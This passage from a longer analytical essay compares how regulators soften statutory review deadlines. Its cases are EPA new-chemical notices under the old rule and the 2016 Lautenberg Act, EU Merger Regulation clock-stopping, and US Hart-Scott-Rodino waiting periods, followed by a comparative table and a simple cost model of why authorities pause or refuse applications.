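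Under the old rule, a company could begin production 90 days after submitting its notice unless EPA determined that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and took action against it, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Section 720.75 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) started the 90 days when EPA received a complete notice. Once they ended, the company could begin even if EPA had not told it that the period was over.

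This was not quite deemed approval, because under the regulation the end of the period did not amount to approval and EPA could still regulate the chemical later. EPA therefore lost less by missing the deadline than a city does when a building permit takes effect automatically. But workers and neighbours could be exposed to the chemical while the agency prepared a rule.

EPA told GAO that before 2016 it had made formal determinations on only about 20 percent of submissions. If the agency raised no issue and took no action within 90 days, it "dropped" the case, according to Bloomberg Environment.

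### How a company could stop the clock

If EPA's staff found a problem, the agency could order restrictions on the chemical or require tests. Companies often accepted the terms in a consent order. EPA acknowledged in the regulation that it might not finish preparing an order within 90 days.

Suppose a company submitted a complete notice on 1 March 2013. On 20 May, ten days before the deadline, an EPA reviewer told it that workers might inhale a harmful dust and that the agency was considering an order. The end of the review period then depended on what the company and the agency did.

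| Response | End of the clock |
|---|---|
| Neither side acts | 30 May |
| The company telephones to ask for a suspension, which can last at most 15 days | 14 June |
| The company asks in writing for a 60-day suspension | 29 July |
| EPA extends the period by the full 90 days | 28 August |
| The company withdraws its notice and files again on 1 July | 29 September |

A suspension paused the review period, and EPA had to agree to it. It had to last for a specified time, but the regulation set no maximum for suspensions requested in writing. The company could use the time to supply data or negotiate the order, and EPA no longer had to choose between acting by 30 May and letting production begin.

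The regulation did not require EPA to raise concerns by a set day. Raising them late gave the agency no extra days, but it left the company less time to answer before an order. It is unclear how often EPA did this. EPA's totals for the years before 2016 cover orders and withdrawn notices, but not suspensions.

EPA could also pause the clock without the company's agreement by declaring a notice incomplete. The company had ten days to object, and EPA then had ten days to respond. If EPA conceded that the notice had been complete, the clock normally resumed where it had stopped. A mistaken declaration could therefore give EPA about 20 extra days, whereas a French town hall gets no extra time from an unlawful request.

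### What the company's consent shows

A company that refused to suspend the clock could not count on starting production on day 91, because EPA could extend the period on its own for good cause. The regulation's examples of good cause included a significant possibility that EPA would regulate the chemical but could not act in time. A company in that position could agree to a pause, or refuse and risk either a hastily written order or an extension it had not agreed to.

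An extension is harder for EPA to use than a suspension. The agency has to publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the company can challenge the extension in court. Extensions cannot total more than 90 days. None of these restrictions applies to a suspension the company agrees to. According to GAO, EPA has used an extension only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown.

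Some companies probably welcomed the delay. A company that expected a test to show that its dust was harmless would rather wait two months than accept an order requiring respirators. But its request for a suspension would look the same as one from a company that felt it had no choice, so the number of requests is weak evidence of how many companies agreed freely. The same problem arises with agreed withdrawals in water certification and timing agreements in merger cases.

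EPA's figures on withdrawn notices are more informative, because the agency counted those "withdrawn in face of action". EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports 1,662 of them by September 2004, about 5 percent of the 32,559 notices submitted since 1979. By June 2016, EPA had counted 2,082 such withdrawals and 1,729 consent orders. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, companies withdrew 171 notices in the face of action, and EPA issued 98 consent orders.

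EPA labels these withdrawals as linked to the prospect of regulation, though some companies may also have lost interest in a product. A withdrawal can protect the public as effectively as an order, because the company cannot make the chemical without filing again. But it leaves no order that a court or another company could examine to learn what worried the agency.

### The 2016 amendment

The Lautenberg Act, which took effect on 22 June 2016, reversed the default outcome. EPA must now make one of five possible determinations about a new chemical's risk and take any required action within the review period (Federal Register, 2024), which is still 90 days. The company cannot make the chemical until EPA has done both, so if EPA misses the deadline, the company has to keep waiting, as Barr did for its generic drugs.

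EPA applied the new requirement to notices it was already reviewing and restarted the clock on all of them. The American Chemistry Council counted 337 of these notices. A law firm's article, *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, puts the number at 334 and reports that about 600 submissions were waiting by January 2017.

Companies still agree to suspensions, even though EPA no longer needs a suspension to prevent production. A company gains nothing by letting the 90-day deadline pass, and if it insists on a decision by then, EPA may prohibit production until the company supplies more information. EPA did so 13 times between June 2016 and May 2022, according to GAO.

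These suspensions also affect whether EPA counts a review as late. The agency told GAO that it did not consider the deadlines for new chemicals missed, because it had obtained voluntary suspensions in almost all cases. When it searched six years of data for late decisions without a suspension, it found 22 and said they were probably data entry errors. GAO counted the calendar days from receipt to completion and found that EPA typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days.

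### Review times and outcomes

GAO's figures for completed premanufacture reviews show how long companies waited and how many chemicals EPA cleared without restrictions. The numbers of completed reviews and the percentages cleared are calculated from GAO's counts.

| Year completed | Reviews completed | Within 90 days | 181 days or more | Cleared without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 12% |
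| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 27% |
| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 55% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 42% |

The table understates the delays because it leaves out unfinished reviews. In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 79 percent of the notices it had received in 2021 and 10 percent of those from 2018. The table also excludes withdrawn notices. Companies withdrew 380 notices of all types between June 2016 and May 2022, or about 64 a year. That is close to the 57 a year withdrawn in the face of EPA action from 2013 to 2015, although the 64 includes withdrawals for any reason.

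GAO's data begin in June 2016, so they do not provide a comparable figure for the old rule. GAO reports that EPA completed 66 percent of reviews within 90 days during the rest of 2016. EPA officials pointed out that this figure is inflated because it covers only 192 days, in which a long review could not have finished.

The amendment also gave EPA much more work. The agency had to make a formal determination on every notice instead of about a fifth of them, and the same law set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market. Funding for this work stayed roughly level for six years. The office responsible had about 300 staff in July 2018 and 305 in the 2022 fiscal year, when it estimated it needed 374. A reorganisation in 2020 moved about 15 percent of the staff reviewing new chemicals to work on existing chemicals. By June 2022, the new chemicals division had two human health assessors.

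Companies caused some of the delay. EPA examined 94 reviews in which late or missing information had forced it to redo its assessment. It found that it sometimes had to redo the assessment several times for the same chemical, which added months.

The legal test changed too. EPA must now consider whether a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, including in reasonably foreseen uses. How the agency applied this test seems to have mattered a great deal. Although the default stayed the same, the share of chemicals EPA cleared without restrictions rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 82 percent in 2019, then fell by about half in two years. Companies gained less freedom in 2019 than these figures suggest, because they still had to notify EPA before using some of the cleared chemicals in a new way.

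### Pressure to decide

The American Chemistry Council, a trade group for chemical companies, blames the backlog on the requirement that EPA make a determination for every chemical. Without the old default, most of the harm falls on the company when EPA doesn't answer a notice. The public may be harmed too, because new chemicals sometimes replace more dangerous ones, as the head of EPA's chemicals office acknowledged to Congress in 2022.

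Suspensions had already weakened the old deadline for chemicals that worried EPA. The default probably did more to speed up reviews of the other chemicals, since EPA could drop those cases after 90 days without writing a decision. Each of those chemicals now needs a determination, and the same few assessors have to handle all the cases.

Reviews of genetically modified microorganisms suggest that ending default approval does not by itself make EPA late. The 2016 law requires a determination for these too, yet EPA completed between 73 and 97 percent of them within 90 days in each year from 2017 to 2021, according to GAO. They may have been easier, since there were only a few dozen a year and EPA cleared nearly all of them without restrictions. Still, an agency with no reason to meet its deadlines would presumably have let more of them run late.

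Critics of the old rule argued that it let chemicals onto the market before anyone knew enough about them. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) concluded that EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" that the agency would identify risks before production began. The act generally did not require companies to test new chemicals before notifying EPA. An environmental group told GAO during its later audit that the law was meant to ensure a thorough evaluation and that speed was the wrong measure of EPA's performance.

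EPA did analyse the dropped chemicals, though often with little data. According to EPA, about 10 percent of notices had led to restrictions, further testing or withdrawal by 2004. A count of dropped chemicals that later turned out to be harmful would be better evidence of how much the default harmed the public, and would help to decide whether the current delays are justified.

A staff shortage is a simpler explanation for the delays than either side's view of the default. In 2023, EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked the resources to run the reviews as intended (Chemical Processing, *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*, 2023). GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) called for a systematic process for managing performance. Michal Freedhoff, then head of EPA's chemicals office, agreed but replied that even "robust strategic plans"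 would be useless without resources, according to Manufacturing Dive.

Restoring the old default without adding staff would end the wait for many companies, but mostly by letting EPA drop cases again. EPA could go back to asking for suspensions to prevent production of the chemicals that worried it.

### Reviews and reform bills in 2026

On 1 June 2026, EPA had 571 new-chemical submissions waiting, down from 584 in January, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Reviews were still taking longer than 90 days. So far that year, EPA had found only 11 chemicals and two microorganisms "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. In every other completed review, it found that the chemical or its proposed use might present such a risk, a finding that requires an order. Douglas Troutman, who heads EPA's chemicals office, blamed the previous administration for the backlog,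 according to The New Lede's *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms*.

House Republicans released a draft bill in January that would fast-track reviews of chemicals approved in certain other countries (The New Lede, *House Republicans move to roll back key protections*). A Senate draft followed in February. It would replace a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with a test of whether it is "not likely" to, and would exempt some chemicals made in small volumes (The New Lede, *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*). Neither draft had been formally introduced by June.

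At a Senate hearing in March, Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition, blamed the delays on ambiguous terms in the 2016 law. He argued that these terms led EPA to restrict even low-risk, biodegradable substances, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Freedhoff told the senators that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year. She also opposed removing the requirement for formal review before new chemicals enter the market. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

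Congress also had to decide what to do about the fees that chemical companies pay. These fees fund about a quarter of the new chemicals programme and were due to expire on 30 September, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). The Senate draft would let EPA keep collecting them for another 20 years, as Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported.

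David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the senators for defined timelines. The law already sets a 90-day deadline, so new timelines would probably help companies only if Congress also limited how long a suspension could last or required EPA to include suspended days in the review times it reports.

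## Merger review: stopped clocks and refiled notifications

EU law treats a merger as cleared if the European Commission does not decide in time, whereas EPA no longer loses control of a new chemical by missing its deadline. However, the Commission can stop the clock without the companies' agreement and has considerable influence over when it starts. In the United States, companies may complete a merger once a waiting period ends, but the government can challenge it afterwards.

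### The Commission's deadlines

The European Union (2004) set these deadlines in its Merger Regulation, which covers deals between companies with large sales in Europe. The companies must notify the Commission of the deal and may not complete it before clearance. The Commission then has 25 working days for a first review (Phase I). If it has serious doubts about the merger's effect on competition, it opens an in-depth investigation (Phase II) and has another 90 working days to clear the merger, with or without conditions, or prohibit it.

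| Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|
| Companies offer remedies in Phase I, or a member state asks to take the case | 25 days become 35 |
| Companies offer remedies on or after day 55 of Phase II | 90 days become 105 |
| Companies request or agree to an extension in Phase II | Up to 20 more days |
| A company is responsible for missing information | Pause with no maximum length |

Remedies are changes that protect competition, such as selling a factory to a rival. A case that used every extension but no pause would take 160 working days, or about seven and a half months.

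Under Article 10(6), a merger counts as cleared if the Commission misses either deadline. The Commission can then no longer prohibit the deal or impose conditions on it. It may also find it harder to reopen the case. The regulation allows it to revoke a clearance decision it has taken if that decision was based on false information from the companies, but the provision does not mention clearance by default.

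It is unclear whether any merger has been cleared because the Commission missed a deadline. The Commission can easily prevent this in Phase I by opening Phase II. This resembles a protective denial, except that the application remains pending and the companies wait several more months. The law firm Dechert, which tracks merger investigations, reported in its *DAMITT 2023 Annual Report* that a growing proportion of cases were going to Phase II. It attributed this partly to the regulation's time limits and partly to the growing complexity of the reviews.

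### Talks before notification

The 25 days begin on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification or, if something was missing, the working day after the missing information arrives. Companies try to avoid an incompleteness notice by sending draft notifications to the Commission's staff and answering questions until the staff are satisfied. No law limits how long these talks last. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), the Commission moves much of its work into this stage so that it does not run out of time in Phase I.

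Cook (2017), in *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*, measured how long companies waited between announcing a deal and formally notifying it.

| Type of case | Average wait in early years | Average wait in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, normal procedure | 53 days (2000) | 112 days (2016) |
| Phase I, simplified procedure | 46 days (2005) | 65 days (2016) |
| Phase II | 54 days (1990–1995) | 127 days (2011–2016) |

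The share of Phase I cases with a wait of 100 days or more rose from 11 percent in 2000 to 32 percent in 2016. These figures only approximate the length of the talks, because some companies approach the Commission in secret before announcing a deal, while others announce it and then take months to prepare their first draft. Cook also left out waits of five days or less and those of more than 300 days, so the averages omit the longest cases.

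Cook, a partner in a law firm that represents merging companies, mainly blames the growing amount of information that a notification must contain, not slow staff. In his experience, the Commission's staff had, if anything, become faster at answering drafts. An EU court overturned three of the Commission's prohibitions in quick succession in 2002 and a clearance in 2006, so the Commission now needs more evidence whether it blocks or clears a merger. Major decisions can exceed 500 pages, three or four times their length around 2001, while the deadlines have hardly changed.

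That explains the complex cases better than the simple ones. The Commission does not write a reasoned decision under the simplified procedure, but the wait before notification grew for those cases too. Cook also notes that the main court rulings date from 2002 and 2006, and the waits kept growing for another decade.

Some companies choose to hold long talks with the Commission before notifying a deal. Facebook notified its purchase of WhatsApp 191 days after announcing it, and the Commission cleared the deal in Phase I. Cook suggests that companies in such cases may have settled difficult questions early to avoid Phase II, though he could not see their confidential discussions. He doubts that this tactic affects the averages much, because only 4 percent of Phase I clearances between 2011 and 2016 involved remedies.

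In 2024, Phase I cases with remedies took an average of 11.2 months from the announcement of the deal, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2024 Annual Report*. The legal limit for such a case is 35 working days, or seven weeks.

The date of notification can affect the outcome of a review as well as its timing. When two mergers affect the same market, the Commission assesses the one notified first as if the other did not exist. It then assesses the second as if the first had gone ahead, and so in a more concentrated market. A company whose talks delay its notification can therefore lose its place to a competitor.

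Britain's competition authority has tried to limit this stage by setting itself a target of 40 working days for talks before notification, which had been taking 65 on average, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*. Companies get no clearance if the authority misses the target, but the target makes the wait visible in the authority's own statistics. The US rules for small antennas go further by counting compulsory pre-filing meetings toward the city's deadline.

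### How the Commission stops the clock

When the Commission needs information during a review, it usually starts with a simple request that gives a date for the answer. If the company misses that date or leaves something out, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision, which suspends the review deadline until the company supplies it. Under the regulation, such a suspension is exceptional, and a company must be responsible for the circumstances that led to it. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *EU pauses probe into Universal's $775m Downtown deal* said the clock can stop if companies "fail to provide, in a timely fashion, an important piece of information".

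The Commission decides what to ask for, how long the company has to answer and whether the answer is complete. A company that misses the date may therefore have been slow, or the Commission may have asked for too much. Companies can challenge a formal request in court. In *Omya AG v Commission* (2009), a Swiss company argued that a request was unnecessary and disproportionate and that the Commission had misused its powers. The Court of First Instance dismissed the case. Even a company with a better argument has little reason to sue during a review, since a judgment may take years when it could answer the request in weeks.

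### Universal's purchase of Downtown

Universal Music Group wanted to buy Downtown, which provides services to independent musicians and record labels, for $775 million. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2025 because it feared that Universal would gain access to sensitive data about rival labels. The original deadline was 26 November, which implies a starting date of 22 July if we count back 90 working days and exclude the Commission's August holiday.

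The Commission stopped the clock on 2 September. Music Business Worldwide's *EU restarts probe into UMG's Downtown deal, sets new deadline* reported on 28 October that the investigation had resumed. The table uses 28 October as the assumed restart date.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Working days used | Calendar days since 22 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Clock stops | About 28 | 42 |
| 28 October | Clock restarts | About 28 | 98 |
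| 26 November | Original deadline | About 50 | 127 |

On the day the investigation should have ended, the Commission had therefore used only about 50 of its 90 days. It approved the purchase with conditions in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Latest news*. By then, Universal had waited more than five months since Phase II began, on top of the time it spent on Phase I and on preparing the notification.

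The Commission can also backdate a pause. It paused its review of a joint venture between the paper companies UPM and Sappi by an order issued on 29 May 2026 but effective from 26 May, according to EUWID's *EU Temporarily Suspends Review of UPM-Sappi Joint Venture* (2026). The earlier date was presumably when the companies' answer was due. Unlike an ordinary pause, a backdated one gives the Commission back days that have already passed, but only those since the company failed to answer.

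### How often the clock stops

The Commission stopped the clock in 17 percent of its Phase II investigations between 2005 and 2009, in 50 percent over the next five years and in 60 percent between 2015 and 2019. These figures come from *Analysing EC Merger Decisions* by Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy that advises merging companies. Over roughly the same period, the time from notification to a Phase II decision grew from around 25 weeks to more than 30. Linklaters' *Rhino EU merger control analysis* reports that the use of pauses increased again in 2021 and 2022 and contributed to longer reviews.

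Some pauses have lasted longer than the 90-day reviews they interrupted. In *DAMITT Q1 2021* (2021), Dechert reported that the Commission had suspended its investigation of Air Canada's bid for the tour operator Transat for more than 100 working days, and its investigation of a merger between the shipbuilders Hyundai and Daewoo for more than 200. Dechert excluded another shipbuilding merger, between Fincantieri and Chantiers de l'Atlantique, from its duration statistics as an outlier. Averages that exclude such cases understate how long a pause can last.

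Phase II investigations averaged 17.3 months in 2023, more than 22 in 2024 and 15.5 in 2025, according to Dechert. The latest drop is weak evidence of a trend, because the Commission completes so few investigations that one or two long ones can change the average. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* counts only 11 significant EU merger investigations in 2025, including Phase I cases with remedies.

On 25 August 2026 the Commission stopped the clock on its review of the merger of two offshore engineering companies, Saipem and Subsea7, with no date for resuming (Offshore's *European Commission suspends in-depth review of Saipem–Subsea7 merger* (2026)). The decision had been due on 16 December, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

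As with EPA's suspensions, the counts do not show who wanted the pauses. Cook writes that suspensions occur "with or without the implicit assent of the notifying parties". Companies that need time to design a remedy may be content to answer late, and the Commission may not mind.

### What companies can do with the deadlines

If the European Commission could not stop the clock, a company could withhold a damaging document and hope that the Commission ran out of time. Stopping the clock removes most of that advantage, since the company cannot complete the deal in the meantime. A misleading answer is a greater risk to the review than a late one, because the Commission may not notice it and the clock keeps running. The Commission has told the investment firm KKR that, in its preliminary view, KKR gave it incorrect or misleading information during a merger investigation in 2024.

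Companies can also affect the deadline by choosing when to offer remedies. An offer made on day 55 of Phase II, rather than earlier, extends the deadline from 90 days to 105. A company can therefore offer earlier if it wants a quick decision, or wait if it wants more time to negotiate. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) gives days 55 to 65 as the window for offers that trigger the extension. According to Cook, by 2017 almost all Phase II cases with remedies also used the full 20 days of agreed extensions, and decisions within the basic 90 days had "all but disappeared".

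In Phase I, companies that fear an in-depth investigation can withdraw the notification and file again, which gives the Commission another 25 working days. Chambers reports that about 2 percent of notifications are withdrawn before Phase II, but that figure includes deals the companies abandoned. Once Phase II has begun, companies can no longer gain time this way, because the Commission must issue a decision unless they convince it that they have abandoned the merger.

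### Deadlines between authorities

The Merger Regulation also sets defaults for when public bodies miss deadlines in deciding who reviews a merger. Companies can ask for a national authority to review their merger instead of the Commission. The member state has 15 working days to object, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as agreeing. If the Commission then fails to decide within 25 working days of receiving the companies' request, the case goes to the member state. These defaults are less drastic than deemed clearance, because an authority still examines the merger.

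A member state can also ask the Commission to hand over a case it is reviewing. If the Commission has neither decided on the request nor taken steps toward a Phase II ruling within 65 working days, the case transfers automatically, but only if the member state has sent a reminder. New York's environmental department gets a similar warning before a permit is granted automatically.

Authorities, like companies, have argued over these deadlines. When Syngenta bought a sunflower seed business from Monsanto, the Spanish competition authority had 15 working days from the notification to ask the Commission to take the case. It asked more than two weeks late and argued that it had suspended its own deadline to gather information (Kluwer Competition Law Blog). The Commission still reviewed the deal. In July 2025 the EU's General Court held that this kind of deadline begins only when somebody actively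 sends the national authority enough information to assess the merger, so merely hearing about a deal does not start it (Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR* (2025)).

### The American waiting period

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal, but they do not gain a clearance because the act preserves the agencies' power to challenge the merger later. An agency that wants to stop a merger before completion has to ask a court.

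If the agency needs more time, it can issue a second request, a large demand for documents and data. The companies must then wait 30 days after substantially complying before they can merge. If they answer slowly, they delay their own merger without reducing the agency's time to review, so the act needs no separate power to stop the clock.

Companies can sometimes avoid a second request by withdrawing and refiling their merger notification. Suppose two companies file on 1 March and the FTC's staff still have a few questions near the end of the month. The buyer withdraws its filing on 30 March and files again on 1 April, and a new 30-day period runs until 1 May. The rules allow one such refiling without a new fee if the buyer files again within two business days. An extra month is a much smaller burden on the companies than a second request, which can take many months to answer.

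Refiling a merger notification is withdraw-and-resubmit by agreement, as on the Klamath, but it is less dangerous to outsiders. The companies cannot merge while they wait, whereas PacifiCorp's dams kept operating on their old terms. Refiling also does not threaten the FTC's power over the deal, since the FTC would keep that power after the deadline anyway.

A timing agreement gives the agency more time at the end of a long investigation. The companies promise not to complete the merger for a set period after they comply with the second request. Under the FTC's 2018 model agreement, that period is 60 to 90 days, compared with 30 under the act. Companies have reason to accept because an agency that runs out of time may sue with the evidence it has, and because the extra time gives them a chance to persuade the staff not to sue.

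### Letters that the investigation remains open

In August 2021 the FTC, which was facing a surge in notifications, announced that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose mergers it could not fully investigate within the waiting period. In the letters it warned that the investigation remained open and that companies completing their deals did so at their own risk. It added that whether a company received a letter did not indicate whether its merger was lawful.

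The letters reminded companies of a risk that the act had always left open, but did not extend the waiting period or give the FTC any new power. Still, a letter about a particular deal worries a buyer or lender more than a general rule does, and the FTC did not have to show that it had found a problem. It also set no date for ending the investigation, so a company could complete its merger without knowing whether the FTC was still investigating.

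Letting a merger proceed while reserving the power to challenge it is also risky for the public. Once companies have combined their staff, factories and data, a court may struggle to separate them. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had reviewed in 2012 and 2014 without blocking them. The agency could still sue years later, but it had to prove its case in a market that had since changed, and a federal judge ruled against it in November 2025.

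It is unclear whether the FTC still sends these letters. Dechert's review of 2025 reports the return of early termination, under which the agencies end the waiting period early for deals that raise no concerns. That would be consistent with the FTC being under less pressure than in 2021. The FTC can sue without sending a letter, so if it stopped sending them, companies would face the same legal risk with less warning.

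## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All the authorities in the table below had a deadline and some way to soften it. The last column shows what happened after a legislature or court blocked the main response.

| Case | Default outcome | Main response | Who bears the cost of delay | Counter-measure | What replaced the banned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York environmental permits | Deemed approval, after a warning letter | Incompleteness notices, with no limit on rounds | Applicant | Each notice must list every gap staff have found | Nothing banned |
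| Texas subdivision plats | Deemed approval | Generic refusals | Developer | Specific written reasons | Stricter completeness checks, studies before filing |
| Minnesota zoning | Deemed approval | Extensions the agency grants itself | Applicant | Limit of 60 extra days | Nothing banned |
| California permits that need an environmental study | Deemed approval | Treating the application as not received | Applicant | A separate general deadline | Nothing banned |
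| Antenna permits | Deemed approval for minor tower changes, a lawsuit for the rest | Incompleteness notices | Wireless company | Early cut-off for notices | Refusal for incompleteness on the last day |
| Water quality certification | State loses its veto | Withdraw-and-resubmit | Pipeline developers; for old dams, people downstream | Courts treat agreed withdrawals as a failure to act | Denial without prejudice |
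| French building permits | Deemed approval | Requests for unlisted documents | Builder | Such requests no longer stop the clock | Requests for listed documents still reset it |
| New chemicals | Production could begin until 2016; continued waiting since | Suspensions agreed with the company | Company | Congress abolished the old default | Suspensions continue |
| EU mergers | Deemed clearance | Long talks before notification, stopped clocks | Merging companies | Pauses only where a company is responsible for missing information | Nothing banned |
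| US mergers | Companies may merge, but the government may still sue | Refiled notifications, timing agreements | Merging companies | One refiling without a new fee | Nothing banned |

A new response followed a ban in three of these cases: Texas plats, antenna permits and water quality certification. The link is clearest in Texas, where Austin tightened its filing rules as the new law took effect. For antennas, the only evidence of a link is a single refusal in Cambridge. In water certification, some states had been denying requests without prejudice for years before the D.C. Circuit ruled against agreed withdrawals, so the ruling at most made an existing practice more attractive.

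An authority that can lawfully gain time has less need to refuse an application. A Minnesota city can extend its own deadline and the European Commission can stop the clock, so neither has to reject an application just because it has not finished reviewing it.

### Why an authority pauses, and then refuses

A calculation with invented numbers shows why banning one response can lead to another. Suppose an authority receives many applications, of which 10 percent are unsound. Approving an unsound application places a burden of 100 units on the authority, refusing a sound one 5, a pause 1 and a proper review 8. These units count only the authority's own staff time, blame and legal trouble.

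| What the authority does | Calculation | Expected cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the clock lapse | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Reviews properly | 8 every time | 8 |
| Refuses everything | 90% × 5 | 4.5 |
| Pauses the clock | 1 every time | 1 |

The authority pauses because pausing burdens it far less than any other choice. If the legislature bans pauses, the authority refuses every application, even though nine in ten are sound. It would review them instead only if the burden of refusing a sound application were more than about 8.9, since 90 percent of 8.9 is about 8.

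A harsher default does not discourage blanket refusals. If a wrongful approval cost the authority 1,000 instead of 100, letting the clock lapse would cost 100 per application, but refusing everything would still cost 4.5. Deemed approval gets the authority to answer on time, but the kind of answer it gives depends on how much a refusal costs it.

The share of unsound applications also matters. If only 5 percent are unsound, a lapse costs 5 and refusing everything costs 4.75. If the legislature then raises the cost of a wrongful refusal to 9, the authority switches from refusing everything to letting the clock lapse, which approves every application unexamined. With these costs, a proper review costs less than a lapse only when more than 8 percent of applications are unsound.

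Where an application stays pending after the deadline, as with Barr's generic drugs, missing the deadline may have little consequence for the authority. The authority then has no reason to refuse the application and little reason to review it. The applicant bears the losses from delay, such as idle land or lost sales, and the authority doesn't take them into account unless a law or a court makes it do so.

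### What a duty to give reasons changes

In Texas, a plat refused with generic comments counts as approved. In the example, the authority would therefore lose the same 10 from a vague refusal as from a lapse. For a refusal to count, its staff have to find a real defect. If that takes a full review, they have already used the 8, and refusing in bulk no longer saves them anything.

A partial check may be enough, though. If a quick look costing 3 finds a minor defect in nearly every application, refusing costs 7.5 in total, slightly less than reviewing. This approach is riskier in Texas, where a city cannot add objections later. If the city refuses on the first defect it finds, an applicant who fixes that defect is entitled to approval, even if the plat has worse ones.

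Lawsuits can also increase what an authority expects to lose by refusing, but only if applicants bring them. To raise that loss from 5 to 8.9, lawsuits must add an average of 3.9 for each sound application refused. If one in ten of those applicants sues and wins, the authority must lose 39 with each defeat. Texas makes defeat more likely by putting the burden of proof on the city, and more expensive by making a losing city pay the owner's legal fees. French developers, by contrast, told auditors that they usually gave in to unlawful demands to protect their reputation, so authorities can expect to lose little by making such demands.

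### What the calculation leaves out

A pause often only postpones the decision. An authority that pauses and then refuses everything spends 5.5, more than if it had refused at the start. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces what the authority spends on the eventual review, or if at least 22 percent of applicants withdraw in the meantime. It may also benefit an official who expects to have changed jobs by the time the clock resumes.

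The example also assumes that reviews are perfect. If reviewers miss one unsound application in five, wrongful approvals add 2 to the cost of a review and bring it to 10, the same as the cost of letting the deadline pass. The cost of a review is also unlikely to stay at 8 when a company files sixty applications in a week.

Applicants also adapt to the rule, so the share of unsound applications depends partly on it. Some will file more careful applications if they expect a refusal for any gap, while others will file thin ones and hope the deadline passes.

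Finally, officials consider more than costs. Wu observes that they may fear bad press or damage to their careers if they miss a deadline, or may think it wrong to override priorities that Congress has set. EPA's reviewers of genetically modified microorganisms mostly met their 90-day deadline, even though the agency would have kept control of those products if it had been late.

A fuller model would let the authority learn as it goes. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, describe a regulator who watches two kinds of evidence about a product such as a drug. One is a steady but noisy signal of how well it works, and the other is the occasional adverse event, such as severe liver damage. The regulator's uncertainty about the drug's quality after time t is

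V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is how much drugs vary in quality to begin with and σ² is the noise in the evidence. With s at 1, σ² at 4 and time in months, the uncertainty is 0.40 after six months, 0.29 after ten and 0.25 after twelve. Each month adds less knowledge than the one before.

In the model, the regulator approves the drug when the evidence first crosses a threshold at which waiting for more is no longer worthwhile. Carpenter and Grimmer add a bonus for deciding by a deadline. The bonus makes decisions faster on average but increases wrongful approvals, often exponentially as the bonus grows. It can also make review times less predictable, the opposite of what a legislature would want from a deadline.

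The regulator in the model can only approve or keep waiting, so the model includes hasty approvals but not protective denials. It also leaves out interaction between the regulator and the politicians who set the deadline. That interaction has mattered a good deal in practice, since the Texas legislature rewrote its platting law within four years of seeing how cities responded.

### Refusals that look the same

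A city that refuses a plat on day 30, citing a missing drainage study, could send the same refusal letter in three different situations. The engineers may need the study to know whether the street will flood. The office may have two reviewers and enough work for six, and the missing study is the quickest ground for clearing the file. Or the officials may want to stop the development.

An overloaded office may have helped cause its own overload. Wu recounts that the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which faced lawsuits over missed deadlines for protecting endangered species, asked Congress to cap its funding for that work. The official in charge of the programme testified that "we would essentially use that as our defense for not doing more". The shortage was real even though the agency had asked for it. The agency may still have had a good reason, because the lawsuits were forcing money into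 one of its duties and the official wanted to balance them all.

When applicants or others sue a federal agency over delay, some courts weigh how long the agency has taken, whom the delay harms, what else the agency has to do and any evidence of bad faith. If an agency acting in good faith could not have met the deadline, a court can give it more time. In a 1974 case that Wu cites, the D.C. Circuit named two such situations, when compliance is technologically impossible and when it would unduly jeopardise other essential programmes.

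Courts also consider whether an agency caused its own emergency. Agencies sometimes argue that a tight deadline excuses them from taking public comments on a regulation. According to Wu, courts tend to be suspicious if the agency did nothing until the deadline was near. They have accepted 49 and 60 days as tight, but not 12 months. Those cases are about regulations, but the same reasoning applies to permits, so a request for a missing study deserves more trust on day 10 than on day 363.

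Most rules in the earlier cases use narrower tests that a court can apply without examining how busy an office was or what its officials intended.

| Test | Where lawmakers or courts use it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authority report the gap by an early date? | Minnesota zoning, antenna permits, French building permits | Reviewers sometimes find a real gap late |
| Is the missing document on a published list? | French building permits, Texas plats since 2023 | The list may include documents the project does not need |
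| Does the refusal name a specific defect? | Texas plats since 2019 | A trivial defect is enough |
| Did the authority raise the objection in its first reply? | Texas plats, antenna permits | Encourages long first lists |
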